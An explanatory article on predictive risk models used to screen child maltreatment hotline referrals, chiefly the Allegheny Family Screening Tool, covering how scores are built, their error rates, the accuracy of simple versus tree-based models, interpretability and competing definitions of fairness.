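# Interpretability, accuracy and fairness in risk models for child maltreatment hotlines

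## How hotline reports are screened and where a risk score comes in

In the United States, anyone who suspects child abuse or neglect can call a hotline run by the state or county child protection agency. The call produces a referral, which may cover one child or several in a household. A call screener at the agency takes the details and then, often with a supervisor or a team, decides whether to screen the referral in, which opens an investigation of the family, or screen it out, which closes it without one. Since 2016, some agencies have also given their screeners a risk score, usually a number from 1 to 20. The score comes from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past records to estimate how likely a later event is for a child. The event is usually removal within two years, meaning that the child leaves home for foster care, in most cases by court order.

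People disagree about whether agencies should use such models at all. They argue partly about whether a worker or parent can understand how a family's records produce its score, and partly about how often the score is misleading and whether it unfairly disadvantages Black, poor and disabled families. The longest record comes from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which the county around Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. It was the first tool of its kind in child welfare, according to the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

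These models support a decision that agencies make millions of times a year. In fiscal year 2024, agencies received about 4,365,000 referrals and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. Some of the screened-in families got an "alternative response", an assessment and an offer of services with no finding about whether maltreatment took place. Agencies confirmed maltreatment of 532,228 children. These figures come from the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* report, the standard federal count, as given in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blog's analysis of it. Most of the confirmed maltreatment was neglect (65.4 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for physical abuse), according to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America. Professionals reporting as part of their jobs made 70.9 percent of the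 reports in 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*, and police and school staff made more than half of those.

### One referral, from the call to the court

Suppose a teacher in Allegheny County calls to report that two siblings, aged five and nine, keep coming to school hungry and say the gas is off at home. The report reaches the county directly or through ChildLine, the state hotline, which forwards it by email.

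Pennsylvania law first separates "child protective services" (CPS) reports, which allege abuse or severe neglect, from "general protective services" (GPS) reports, which cover less serious neglect and other concerns. The county must begin investigating a CPS report within 24 hours, whatever the risk score. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the AFST, notes that the county does not use the tool to screen such allegations. The score matters only for GPS reports, which are far more common. In 2024 the state received 176,496 GPS reports and 41,070 CPS reports. Pennsylvania leaves its GPS reports out of the federal database, so most of the families that the AFST scores do not appear in the national totals above.

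A call about two hungry children in a home where the gas has been cut off is classified as a General Protective Services (GPS) report. The screener records both children, their parents, the person whom the caller blames and any other adult at the address. The screener then looks these people up in the county's data warehouse, which links records from 21 sources, and generates the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) score. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the decision.

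The supervisor can screen the referral out, screen it in, or first order a field screen, which is a visit to check on the children before deciding whether to investigate fully. When the county launched the AFST, it began requiring a field screen if a child was three or younger, if a child was in home or online schooling, or if the family had reached its fourth referral in two years without an investigation. None of these rules applies to the siblings, so nobody has to see them or speak to their parents before the decision.

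This procedure depends on having enough staff. The office took 15,768 referrals in 2017. In 2019 it had 23 screener positions, with as few as four people working on a weekend evening. In late 2017, short of staff and facing more calls than usual, screeners began sorting referrals into piles by how serious they sounded before running the score. A week or two later, some referrals in the "likely not serious" pile turned out to have high scores. Managers had no monitoring that would have caught this, and the county now tracks delays in scoring.

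If the supervisor screens the teacher's referral in, a caseworker investigates. Neither the caseworker nor the court can see the score. A judge rules on removal, and the parents, the children and the county each have a lawyer. Under the first version of the tool, the county opened a case for services after about 39 percent of GPS investigations, and about 9 percent of the referrals it screened in led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. Among children the county screened in between 2010 and 2014, 13 percent entered foster care within two years, as did 5 percent of those it screened out.

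### Judgment, a checklist or a model

The oldest way to make this decision is for a worker to weigh what the caller said and what is in the files. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) point out that workers often choose without visiting or speaking to the family, and that they struggle to use case histories systematically when a referral involves many people. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017), who developed the AFST, give an example of inconsistent screening in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*. One screener may give heavy weight to a father's recent trouble with the law, while another ignores the same fact about a different father.

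The developers also reviewed decisions that Allegheny's screeners had made without a score. The screeners had closed the referrals of one in four of the children whom the model would have screened in. They had also opened investigations in 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, of which 1 percent led to removal. This suggests inconsistency, but because the comparison relies on the model's own risk ratings, it cannot by itself prove that the screeners chose badly.

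Structured Decision Making (SDM) replaces a worker's free judgment with a form of fixed questions and published rules that turn the answers into a recommendation. Kentucky uses an SDM tool at intake. *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a Kentucky Legislative Research Commission report that the legislature's oversight committee adopted in October 2026, describes the steps. A pre-screening stage and an automatic screen-out stage come first. The worker then marks which allegations meet the criteria, and the tool produces a preliminary decision. Staff check a list of cases that call for consultation before they make the decision final. A further set of questions determines how fast an investigator must respond. Other SDM forms use point totals to sort families into risk levels from low to very high.

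Anyone with the form can retrace such a decision, which is a major advantage. But the form holds only what the worker enters, under criteria fixed in advance. The Kentucky staff list three common criticisms of the state's intake process: its criteria are narrower than the statute, it does not link repeated reports on a family, and its neglect screening does not distinguish neglect from poverty. The last problem arises in the case of the two hungry children and the unpaid gas bill.

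With a predictive risk model, a computer reads the files. It pulls the records of everyone on the referral and gives each item the same weight every time. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared the first AFST with an SDM risk form that other researchers had tested in California. They split the AFST scores into groups the same sizes as the SDM levels. Children in the AFST's top group were 23 times as likely to enter foster care as children in its bottom group, compared with 9 times for SDM. The gap is large, but the AFST's own developers made the comparison. They used records from two different states, followed the Allegheny children for two years and the California children for 18 months, and measured SDM only on families already under investigation.

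### What goes into the AFST score

The county replaced its first model in November 2018. The details here are for the second version, which Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. They started with 451 variables for each child on each referral and cut these to 126 using LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak inputs by setting their weights to zero.

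The largest group of variables covers earlier contact with child protection: how many referrals in the past 90, 365 or 548 days, how many opened cases, and any past foster care. Others count the months that parents, alleged perpetrators and the children have spent in the county jail or on juvenile probation. Birth records supply the mother's age, education and marital status, whether she smoked before the pregnancy, and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. Other variables cover past use of mental health or addiction services, the local poverty rate, the type of allegation, and whether the call came in the morning. The county dropped welfare and food-assistance records from this version because the data feed had changed, but the Medicaid and neighbourhood variables still reflect poverty. The model does not use race directly, since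 the county found that adding it did not make the score more accurate.

The model predicts court-ordered removal within two years of a referral that the county screened in. The county's web page describes the score more loosely, as "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". Nobody can observe harm across all families, so the model uses removal as a proxy. The developers chose removal because deaths and near-deaths are too rare to model and GPS cases have no very meaningful definition of confirmed maltreatment. The county also points out that a judge, not the agency, orders removal, but a family comes before the judge only after agency staff have screened it in, investigated it and asked for the order.

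The computer ranks the estimates and divides them into twenty equal groups, so a child with a score of 20 is in the top 5 percent. Each child gets a score, but the screener sees only the highest one on the referral, shown on a bar that runs from green to red. If the nine-year-old scores 12 and the five-year-old 16, the screener sees 16. A household with many children is therefore more likely to show a high score. As a result, scores of 18 to 20 cover 15 percent of child records, but 24 percent of referrals meet the conditions of the high-risk protocol, the rule that makes "screen in" the default above a set score.

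| | Condition | Default | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk protocol | Highest score above 17, and a child aged 16 or younger | Screen in, unless a supervisor overrides with a written reason | 24% |
| Low-risk protocol | Highest score below 11, and every child at least 12 | Screen out, unless staff override | 4% |
| Neither | All other referrals | None; staff see the number and decide | 72% |

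When either protocol applies, the screener sees a text label instead of the number. The siblings' score of 16 puts them in the last row. If the five-year-old had scored 18, the screen would have shown "High-Risk Protocol" and the supervisor would have had to write a justification for closing the referral. The first version had a similar rule, which the county called a "mandatory screen-in", but supervisors screened in only 61 percent of the referrals it covered. Some families get no score because the county holds nothing on them beyond basic facts such as age and address. In April 2017, this applied to about 10 percent of referrals.

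### Counting the errors

In 2019, Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the high-risk rule on referrals that they had not used to build the model. The rule flagged 23.8 percent of them. Of the flagged referrals, 47.6 percent ended in a removal within two years, and these made up 53.7 percent of all referrals that ended in a removal in that period. For 1,000 referrals, these percentages give the following counts.

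| | Removal within two years | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

The 125 are false positives, meaning the rule flagged the family but no removal followed. The false positive rate is their share of all referrals without a removal, 125 out of 789, or 16 percent. The 98 are false negatives, meaning a removal followed but the rule had not flagged the family. The false negative rate is their share of all referrals with a removal, 98 out of 211, or 46 percent. Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of all referrals that the rule got right, 113 plus 664 out of 1,000, or 77.7 percent.

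That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a useless rule that flags nobody would be right about all 789 families without a removal and so score 78.9 percent. Researchers therefore prefer the AUC, which does not reward a model for predicting the common outcome. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who had the outcome above a randomly chosen child who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

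The counts above give 211 × 789 possible pairs. The flag ranks the right family higher in 45 percent of them and the wrong one higher in 7 percent. In the remaining 48 percent, both families have a flag or neither does, and a coin toss settles the tie. Counting half of these ties as correct gives an AUC of 0.69. The model's full estimates break nearly all the ties, and the second version's AUC, measured child by child, is about 0.76.

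The table covers only referrals that the county had screened in, since nobody knows what an investigation would have led to in the others, a problem researchers call selective labels. And because removal is a proxy, some "errors" may not be errors. The 125 may include children who suffered harm but stayed at home, or families who got help in time because of the investigation.

Wrongly investigating a family does a different kind of harm from wrongly screening out a report. A wrongly investigated family faces strangers' questions about its private life, disruption at home and the stigma of suspicion. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a post from a university research group, calls an unwarranted investigation "intrusive and damaging" and adds that over half of Black children in the United States go through an investigation, twice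 the share of white children. An investigation may also benefit a family if it is the only way into good services.

A family that the agency wrongly leaves alone may go without help while a child suffers further abuse. In Allegheny County, 21 children died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral made between April 2010 and February 2015. Screeners had closed ten of those referrals. The model would not have identified every case either. The researchers could calculate scores for 18 of the referrals, and half of those scored 15 or higher.

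Lowering the threshold from 17 would flag some of the 98 missed families, but it would also flag more families like the 125. Deciding how many needless investigations are worth one averted injury is a value judgment rather than a statistical question, and the developers call the threshold "normative".

### Three aims

Agencies want a model that people can understand, that makes few errors and that treats groups of families equally, but these aims may conflict. The developers wrote in 2017 that methods which combine many decision trees are often more accurate than regression, but are a "black box" that makes it harder to see why a family scored high. A LASSO model adds up a list of weights, so in principle a person can trace any score, but with 126 weights this is hard in practice. The developers also warned that even researchers could not interpret their first, shorter list of variables,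 because the selection method drops strong predictors that overlap with others. A fully interpretable model would have to be much smaller and might make more errors.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes equity concerns as a primary constraint on the adoption of algorithms. The county acknowledges that leaving race out of the inputs does not settle these concerns, because jail records and other inputs correlate with race, possibly through institutional bias. By the end of 2017, 47 percent of Black children had received a score of 15 or more, compared with 39 percent of white children. The gap could reflect real differences in danger to children or differences in how callers, police and courts had treated their families, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. An agency that removes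 the inputs that contribute to the gap may lose information that helps it find children at risk, but keeping them may send investigators to some families partly because earlier officials watched those families more closely.

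## Tests on past records: how much accuracy a simpler model gives up

Researchers can use old case files to test the developers' 2017 warning that tree-based methods often beat regression. With several years of an agency's records, they can see which referrals ended in a removal, build rival models on some of the referrals, and count how often each model is right about the rest. In Allegheny County in early 2017, a complex model looked far more accurate than the regression in use. By 2019, after the tests had improved, the gap between complex models and a well-built regression was too small to measure.

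### How the tests work, and how one went wrong

For the second version of the AFST, Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014. Each record covers one child on one referral, so a call about two siblings produces two records. The researchers described each child from the data on file on the day of the call, then checked whether the child entered foster care within two years. They kept only the 45,801 records of referrals the county had screened in, because the model estimates the chance of removal for a family the county investigates.

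They trained the models on 32,224 of these records, finding the weights or rules that best fit what happened to those children, and held back the other 13,577 for testing. A flexible model can fit its training records too closely, picking up chance patterns that don't hold for other families. Testing on the held-back records reveals this because they weren't used in training.

This only works if the held-back records are new to the model, and in the test of the first AFST they were not. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (2018) describes two mistakes in that test, which Chouldechova and colleagues, a team that included the tool's developers, later corrected. The developers had divided the records at random, so one sibling could be in the training set and another in the test set. Siblings on the same referral tend to leave home together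 or stay together, so the training data revealed many of the test answers. The developers had also used all the records, including the test records, to choose which 71 inputs to keep. After both corrections, a rebuilt copy of the first AFST had an AUC of 0.74, compared with the published figure of about 0.77.

The leak inflated a complex model's measured accuracy far more. Early in 2017, Vaithianathan and colleagues tried a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, and got an AUC of 0.88. Flagging the top quarter of the forest's scores would have caught 77 percent of the children who later went into foster care, against 58 percent for the regression. They recommended adding the forest's flag to the tool. When Chouldechova and colleagues tested a random forest on a data split without the leak, its AUC was 0.77 and it caught 58 percent.

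The siblings probably explain most of that drop. A tree can divide the records into groups so small that one group holds little more than one family. Siblings share most of their inputs, such as their parents' jail records, so the tree can base the younger child's estimate largely on the older child's outcome. A regression applies the same weights to every family, so it is much less prone to this.

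Even a clean split between training and test data tests a model only on past referrals. At the end of 2014, Pennsylvania expanded the group of people legally required to report suspected abuse, and referrals rose. A test on records that stop in July 2014 cannot measure how well a model ranks the families these new callers report. The test also leaves out families whose referrals the county screened out. Chouldechova and colleagues could check the models on these families only if someone soon reported them again and the county then investigated. Their early results suggested that the models worked well for these children too.

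### Four models on the same referrals

The 2019 test compared four ways of building the AFST. Logistic regression gives each of the 451 inputs a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. LASSO uses the same formula but puts a price on weights. Training looks for the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights)

where λ (lambda) is the price. An input keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by more than the weight costs, and all other weights fall to exactly zero. To find a good λ, the researchers trained on nine tenths of the training records and checked the result on the remaining tenth, then repeated this with each tenth in turn. The winning model kept 126 inputs.

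The random forest had 500 trees, each a flowchart of yes-or-no questions built on a random sample of records. XGBoost built 1,000 trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The table shows how the four models did on the held-back referrals. A "flag" means the referral meets the high-risk protocol, and the range after each AUC is its 95 percent confidence interval, which indicates how far chance could have moved the figure.

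| Model | AUC | Referrals flagged | Flagged referrals that ended in removal | Share of all later removals flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.640 (0.627–0.654) | 23.4% | 35.4% | 39.3% |
| LASSO | 0.760 (0.748–0.772) | 23.8% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| Random forest | 0.763 (0.752–0.775) | 25.1% | 47.6% | 56.6% |
| XGBoost | 0.758 (0.747–0.770) | 26.2% | 46.2% | 57.4% |

The big gap in this table is between logistic regression with and without a penalty on its weights. Without the penalty, the model had to give a weight to all 451 inputs, including many that were mostly noise, and it did badly on new families. Adding the penalty fixed this. Replacing the formula with hundreds of trees then added almost nothing to the AUC.

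The tree methods catch a slightly larger share of later removals, but they also flag more families. Out of 1,000 referrals, of which 211 end in a removal, the LASSO flags 238 and catches 113 of the removals, while the random forest flags 251 and catches 119. If the LASSO flagged 13 more families, it would probably catch two to six more removals, because the removal rate just below its threshold should lie between the 13 percent for all unflagged families and the 48 percent for flagged ones. At an equal number of investigations, the forest would therefore catch zero to four more removals per 1,000 referrals than the LASSO.

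The trees have a clearer advantage at the bottom of the scale. Under the low-risk protocol, the LASSO would have recommended closing about three referrals per 1,000 in which a removal followed, and XGBoost about one. The researchers found no reliable difference between the four models on deaths and near-deaths. Each extra point on the 20-point scale was associated with 0.074 more such events per 1,000 children for the LASSO, and 0.059 to 0.070 more for the other models.

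The researchers note that the models, though equally accurate, score different families above 17. For some parents, the choice of algorithm therefore determines whether "screen in" is the default, even though no test can show which algorithm is better.

Vaithianathan and colleagues chose the LASSO after looking at accuracy within the high-risk group and at whether each model worked equally well for Black children and others. Their other reasons were about maintenance. The tool draws on many linked databases whose contents change over time, and a list of weights is easier to install and check than a long sequence of trees, which is hard to debug. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reports in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that a glitch gave screeners some wrong scores in the tool's first year. The developers did not list making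 scores understandable to screeners or parents as a reason, although the county gives out the weights on request.

A year earlier, Chouldechova and colleagues, using about 800 inputs and the clean split, had got 0.80 for XGBoost and 0.74 for the copy of the first AFST. XGBoost caught 61 percent of later removals, compared with 54 percent for the copy. They attributed the improvement largely to replacing regression with trees, and wrote that it made the model less interpretable, but they had not included a LASSO. By 2019 the inputs had changed, XGBoost had fallen to 0.76, and the LASSO matched it. Most of the accuracy loss attributed to using a simple formula had come from an outdated way of choosing inputs.

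### What each version predicts

The first AFST contained two models. One estimated the chance of removal if the county screened the referral in. The other, with 59 inputs, estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the referral out. Screeners saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the referral. If the only child scored 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, they saw 15.

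The second version dropped the re-referral model. A high re-referral score could mean that the parents were fighting over custody or that neighbours kept calling about the same problem, and screeners did not think such calls deserved an investigation. Racial imbalance is also greatest at the reporting stage, so a model that predicts future calls tends to rank Black children higher. In a comparison with hospital records, the re-referral score added no information about later injuries beyond what the removal score provided. Chouldechova and colleagues add that county leaders had never backed the re-referral model and that the 2014 change in reporting law had made its training data out of date. The remaining model predicts only removal, which is also a flawed proxy for harm.

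The second version added the type of allegation, which the first had ignored even though screeners relied on it heavily, and dropped most of the mental health diagnoses because their classification had changed. Scores from a third version begin in July 2019. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes the evaluated score as a LASSO. By 2024 the county had loosened the rule for low-risk referrals, making "screen out" the default for scores of 1 to 12 if every child was at least seven.

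### The same comparison elsewhere

Tree-based models sometimes beat regression. In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues trained a LASSO, a random forest and XGBoost on 154,803 records from the Denver area and tested them on another 66,716. XGBoost had the highest AUC and the largest share of removals in its top 10 percent of scores. The developers knowingly gave up some accuracy and chose the LASSO for Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, because it was easier to deploy and interpret. Their sample was more than four times the size of Allegheny's, and larger samples tend to favour complex models, which need more data to find patterns that hold up.

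Palmer, Tsang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Risk of Child Maltreatment at Birth*, compared a wider range of models. They used California birth records to predict whether anyone would report a child for maltreatment before age five, so their results concern all newborns, not families reported to a hotline. A plain regression had an AUC of 0.779, a single decision tree 0.762, a random forest 0.789 and a deep neural network 0.787. A generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per input so that a person can look at each curve, had an AUC of 0.778.

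Palmer and colleagues conclude that deep networks have the potential to do significantly better than the other models. They rely mainly on the share of cases classified correctly, which was 76.3 percent for the network and 71.6 percent for regression, with a wide margin of error. But the AUCs of the best and worst of the five models differ by less than 0.03.

Data seems to matter more for accuracy than the choice of algorithm. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.83 for a LASSO with 292 inputs from the child protection system's own records. Supervisors there use it during investigations, not at the hotline. Of the children in its top tenth, 56.9 percent went into foster care within two years, compared with 8 percent of the others. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes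 a model from the same family as XGBoost that used only health insurance claims to predict abuse and neglect. Its AUC was 0.62, and it wrongly flagged about nine in ten of the children without the outcome. The two models were tested on different populations and outcomes, so the exact gap means little, but a powerful algorithm did not make up for thin records.

Some outcomes may be close to unpredictable from any available data. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) tested machine learning on a survey that followed families over time. For questions such as whether a teenager had seen police stop someone at school, the best machine-learning method explained about 1 percent of the variation in answers, and the simpler benchmark explained none.

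### Three meanings of "interpretable"

So far, "simple" has meant that a person can write down how the inputs combine into the score. People also call a model interpretable when it has few enough inputs that someone can work through it on paper, or when a worker recognises each input as a fact about the family. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universal agreement on what "interpretable" means, but adds that people generally find regressions, point scores and decision trees comprehensible when they have few parameters.

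A LASSO with hundreds of inputs has a simple formula but can still be hard to interpret. If a father spent one month of the past year in the county jail, the second AFST counts this in four separate inputs: his months in jail over one year, the same figure as a percentage, and both measures again over three years. If the referral also names him as the alleged perpetrator, three more inputs change. No single weight therefore gives the effect of a month in jail on the score, and a weight that looks odd alone may only be offsetting another. Some inputs are also unfamiliar, such as whether the county's computer system had given the child an identification number before the day of the call, or whether the father's education is missing from the birth record.

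Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for using simpler models in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation attached to a black box is in effect a second model that imitates the original. The explanation is wrong wherever the two disagree, and if they always agreed, it could replace the black box. Rudin also doubts that simpler models are usually less accurate. She argues that when records are organised into meaningful columns, many different models tend to reach nearly the same accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

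Allegheny's results support Rudin on the formula, since the LASSO tied with the trees. They are much weaker evidence on models with few inputs, which are the kind she has in mind. The available evidence on those is discouraging but weak, because it comes from rules that researchers wrote by hand and nobody had optimised. Vaithianathan and colleagues (2017) compared the first AFST with rules that a worker could apply from memory. One rule flagged every referral in which someone on the call had at least two referrals in the past year. It covered 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of the children on them went into foster care within two years. In the top 21 percent of the model's scores, the figure was 27 percent. Another rule flagged referrals with a child under seven and at least one referral in the past year, and the figures were 14 percent for the rule and 31 percent for the model.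 About 10 percent of all referred children went into foster care, so the rules were only a little better than picking families at random.

Structured Decision Making (SDM), which uses a few familiar inputs, did worse than a model in California. According to the county's 2024 review, 74.9 percent of the children in the model's top 7 percent later entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of the equally large group that the SDM form rated "very high risk". This comparison slightly favors the model, because its developers trained it to predict foster care, whereas the SDM form is designed to predict further maltreatment. Yet the model also did better on confirmed allegations, by 33.0 percent to 12.8 percent. These comparisons, too, come from people who built or use such models, and another tool with equally few inputs might predict better than a form filled in by hand.

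Statisticians have better ways of making a short list. Berk Ustun and Rudin developed SLIM, which searches for the most accurate score that uses only small whole-number points, such as +2 or −1, and as few inputs as possible. A later version, RiskSLIM, also produces probabilities. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) argues that both should optimise the value of the resulting decisions instead of statistical fit. In child protection, that would mean deciding in advance how many needless investigations one averted injury is worth. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) prefers even simpler checklists for doctors, such as "act if at least three of these items apply", because adding up points takes effort at a bedside.

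These methods come mostly from medicine and criminal justice, and none of the hotline comparisons above includes one. The most relevant test would compare an optimised list of about ten inputs with a LASSO on the same referrals. Until someone runs that test, we won't know how much accuracy a hotline would lose by using a model that a screener could work through on paper.

Even that model would not explain why a child is at risk, which is a parent's main question. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a person may understand exactly how the inputs produced a high score and still not know the reason for the risk, because the weights describe correlations, not causes.

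### From weights to a score of 16

The case of the two hungry siblings from the previous section illustrates how this kind of regression produces a score. The weights and cut-offs are invented, and the real model has many more inputs, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Input | Weight | Five-year-old | Nine-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.20 | −3.20 | −3.20 |
| Referrals in the past year | +0.35 each | +0.70 (two) | +0.35 (one) |
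| Parent in county jail in the past year | +0.60 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Medicaid paid for the birth | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Child aged 9 to 12 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| **Total** | | **−1.65** | **−2.40** |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) turns each total into a probability. It gives 1 / (1 + 5.21), or 16 percent, for the five-year-old and 8 percent for the nine-year-old. Suppose the 5 percent of past children who make up score 16 had probabilities between 15 and 19 percent, and the range for score 12 included 8 percent. The siblings then score 16 and 12, and the screener sees 16.

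Information is lost at almost every stage. Before any calculation, the father's time in jail becomes a number of months, with no record of whether the charge was violence or unpaid fines. The teacher's call becomes a date, a time of day and a category of allegation, so the gas bill may not count. Once the weights are added up, the total doesn't show which inputs mattered. A child with four referrals in the past year, the same Medicaid birth and no parent in jail would have a total of −1.55, a probability of 17.5 percent and the same score of 16, although a worker might respond to the two families very differently.

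Converting the total to a probability loses no information, because each total has exactly one probability, but converting the probability to a score loses a lot, because the scores divide children into groups of equal size, not equal steps of risk. *Better Together* (2025), a study of a similar tool in another county, gives the predicted chance of removal as under 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for 15 and 48 percent for 20. The predicted chance therefore rises more than twice as much between scores 15 and 20 as between 1 and 15. A screener who reads 16 out of 20 as "80 percent" is wrong by a factor of five in this example. An easy remedy is to show the probability as well, as the tool in that study did in a corner of the screen.

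A score also depends on which children the developers used for comparison. In Colorado they set the cut-offs using families from the whole Denver area, so children in wealthy Douglas County get low scores more often than they would if the county ranked only its own children. The display then leaves out the nine-year-old's score and, when a protocol applies, shows no number.

### Checking the scores against hospital records

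All the accuracy figures above measure how well a model predicts what the child protection system does. If the county removes children from some families too readily, a model can get a high AUC by predicting those mistakes. Hospital records provide a partly independent check.

In the first such study, Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the county's referrals to visits at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. Physical assaults had sent 3.14 percent of the children who scored 20 to the hospital, 17 times the rate among those who scored 1 (0.18 percent). The ratio was 21 for self-inflicted injuries but only 1.4 for accidental falls. If the score mostly reflected how often a family uses hospitals, these ratios should have been much closer.

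*Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, *JAMA Pediatrics*, 2020) is a fuller version. It covers 47,305 children and compares children with scores in the top 5 percent to those in the bottom 50 percent.

| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Top 5% of scores | Bottom 50% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
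| Injury linked to abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The researchers used cancer as a placebo, since maltreatment does not cause it, and found no link between cancer and the score. All the hospital visits were before the end of 2015, and the county launched the tool later, so the scores could not have influenced any doctor's judgment.

In the second version, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared children whom the high-risk rule would have flagged with all other children, counting only hospital visits after the referral. The odds of an abuse injury were 1.46 times as high for flagged children. This difference is much smaller than in the journal article, partly because the flagged group is larger and the comparison group includes children with medium scores. The placebo test, which used cancer visits, failed for one group, children who were not Black. Among them,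 the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high for flagged children, slightly above the 1.60 for abuse injuries. This may be chance, since cancer is rare and the researchers ran many comparisons, but it may also mean that high scores partly reflect how much contact a family has with the hospital.

*Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk* (Putnam-Hornstein, Prindle and colleagues, 2021) found that in San Diego County, a model's risk level was strongly associated with injuries related to maltreatment but not with other medical visits. This makes Allegheny's result less likely to be peculiar to one hospital. The Douglas County researchers found that about 31 percent of children who died or nearly died had scored 19 or 20 on a referral more than 60 days earlier, while 3.7 percent had scored in the bottom quarter. Both checks suggest that a model trained on removals also ranks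 children by danger to some extent.

This evidence has limits that more hospital data would not remove. Poverty can raise a family's score, and it can also raise a child's risk of injury through unsafe housing or a violent neighbourhood, even if the parents do not maltreat the child. The "physical assault" category includes injuries from a fight with another teenager. Doctors decide which injuries to record as abuse, and if they suspect poor parents more readily, hospital files share a bias with child protection files. Neglect, the most common reason for a referral, often leads to no hospital visit, so the check is least informative for cases like the two hungry siblings.

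The numbers are also small in absolute terms. Even in the top 5 percent of scores, only about 2 of every 1,000 children had a recorded hospital visit for abuse. And a link between scores and injuries does not show that investigating more high-scoring families would have prevented any injuries. Every child in these studies had already been referred, and Allegheny County was screening in about half of its referrals in those years, so some of the injured children had probably already been investigated.

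## The mathematics of fairness when the true outcome is unseen

A model can rank children well overall and still make different mistakes about different groups. In Allegheny County, Black children have received high scores more often than white children. Whether that gap is unfair depends partly on the definition of fairness, and a single score usually can't satisfy all the common definitions at once. It also depends on the outcome the county checks the score against. The county wants to know which children are in danger, but its records show which children were removed, and the two may differ more often for some families than for others.

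### Three definitions

Statistical parity means that a rule flags the same share of each group. It is easy to check because it doesn't depend on what happened to the children afterwards. But it also doesn't account for differences in danger between groups, so a county could achieve it by flagging safe families in one group or ignoring endangered children in another.

Calibration means that a given score carries the same probability of the outcome in every group. If 30 percent of the Black children who score 18 later enter foster care, so should 30 percent of the white children who score 18. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that otherwise a screener would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the family's race. Predictive parity is similar but applies only to flags. It requires every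 group to have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that turn out right.

Equalized odds means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are the same in every group. Families that will never face a removal should be equally likely to be flagged whatever their race, and a rule should miss the same share of removals in each group.

The conflict between these definitions became famous through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk rating as white defendants who did not. The tool's maker replied that its high-risk ratings were right equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides had their numbers right.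 In the disputed data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants had reoffended, and with rates that far apart the two kinds of fairness can't both hold.

### Why the definitions conflict

The proof takes a few lines of counting. Take a group of N referrals, and let p be the share that end in a removal, so there are pN removals. The rule misses a share FNR of these (the false negative rate) and flags the rest, which gives pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. If a share PPV of all flags are correct, then each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N referrals without a removal gives the false positive rate:

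FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With the figures for the AFST's high-risk rule, the formula gives a false positive rate of 16 percent, the same as the direct count.

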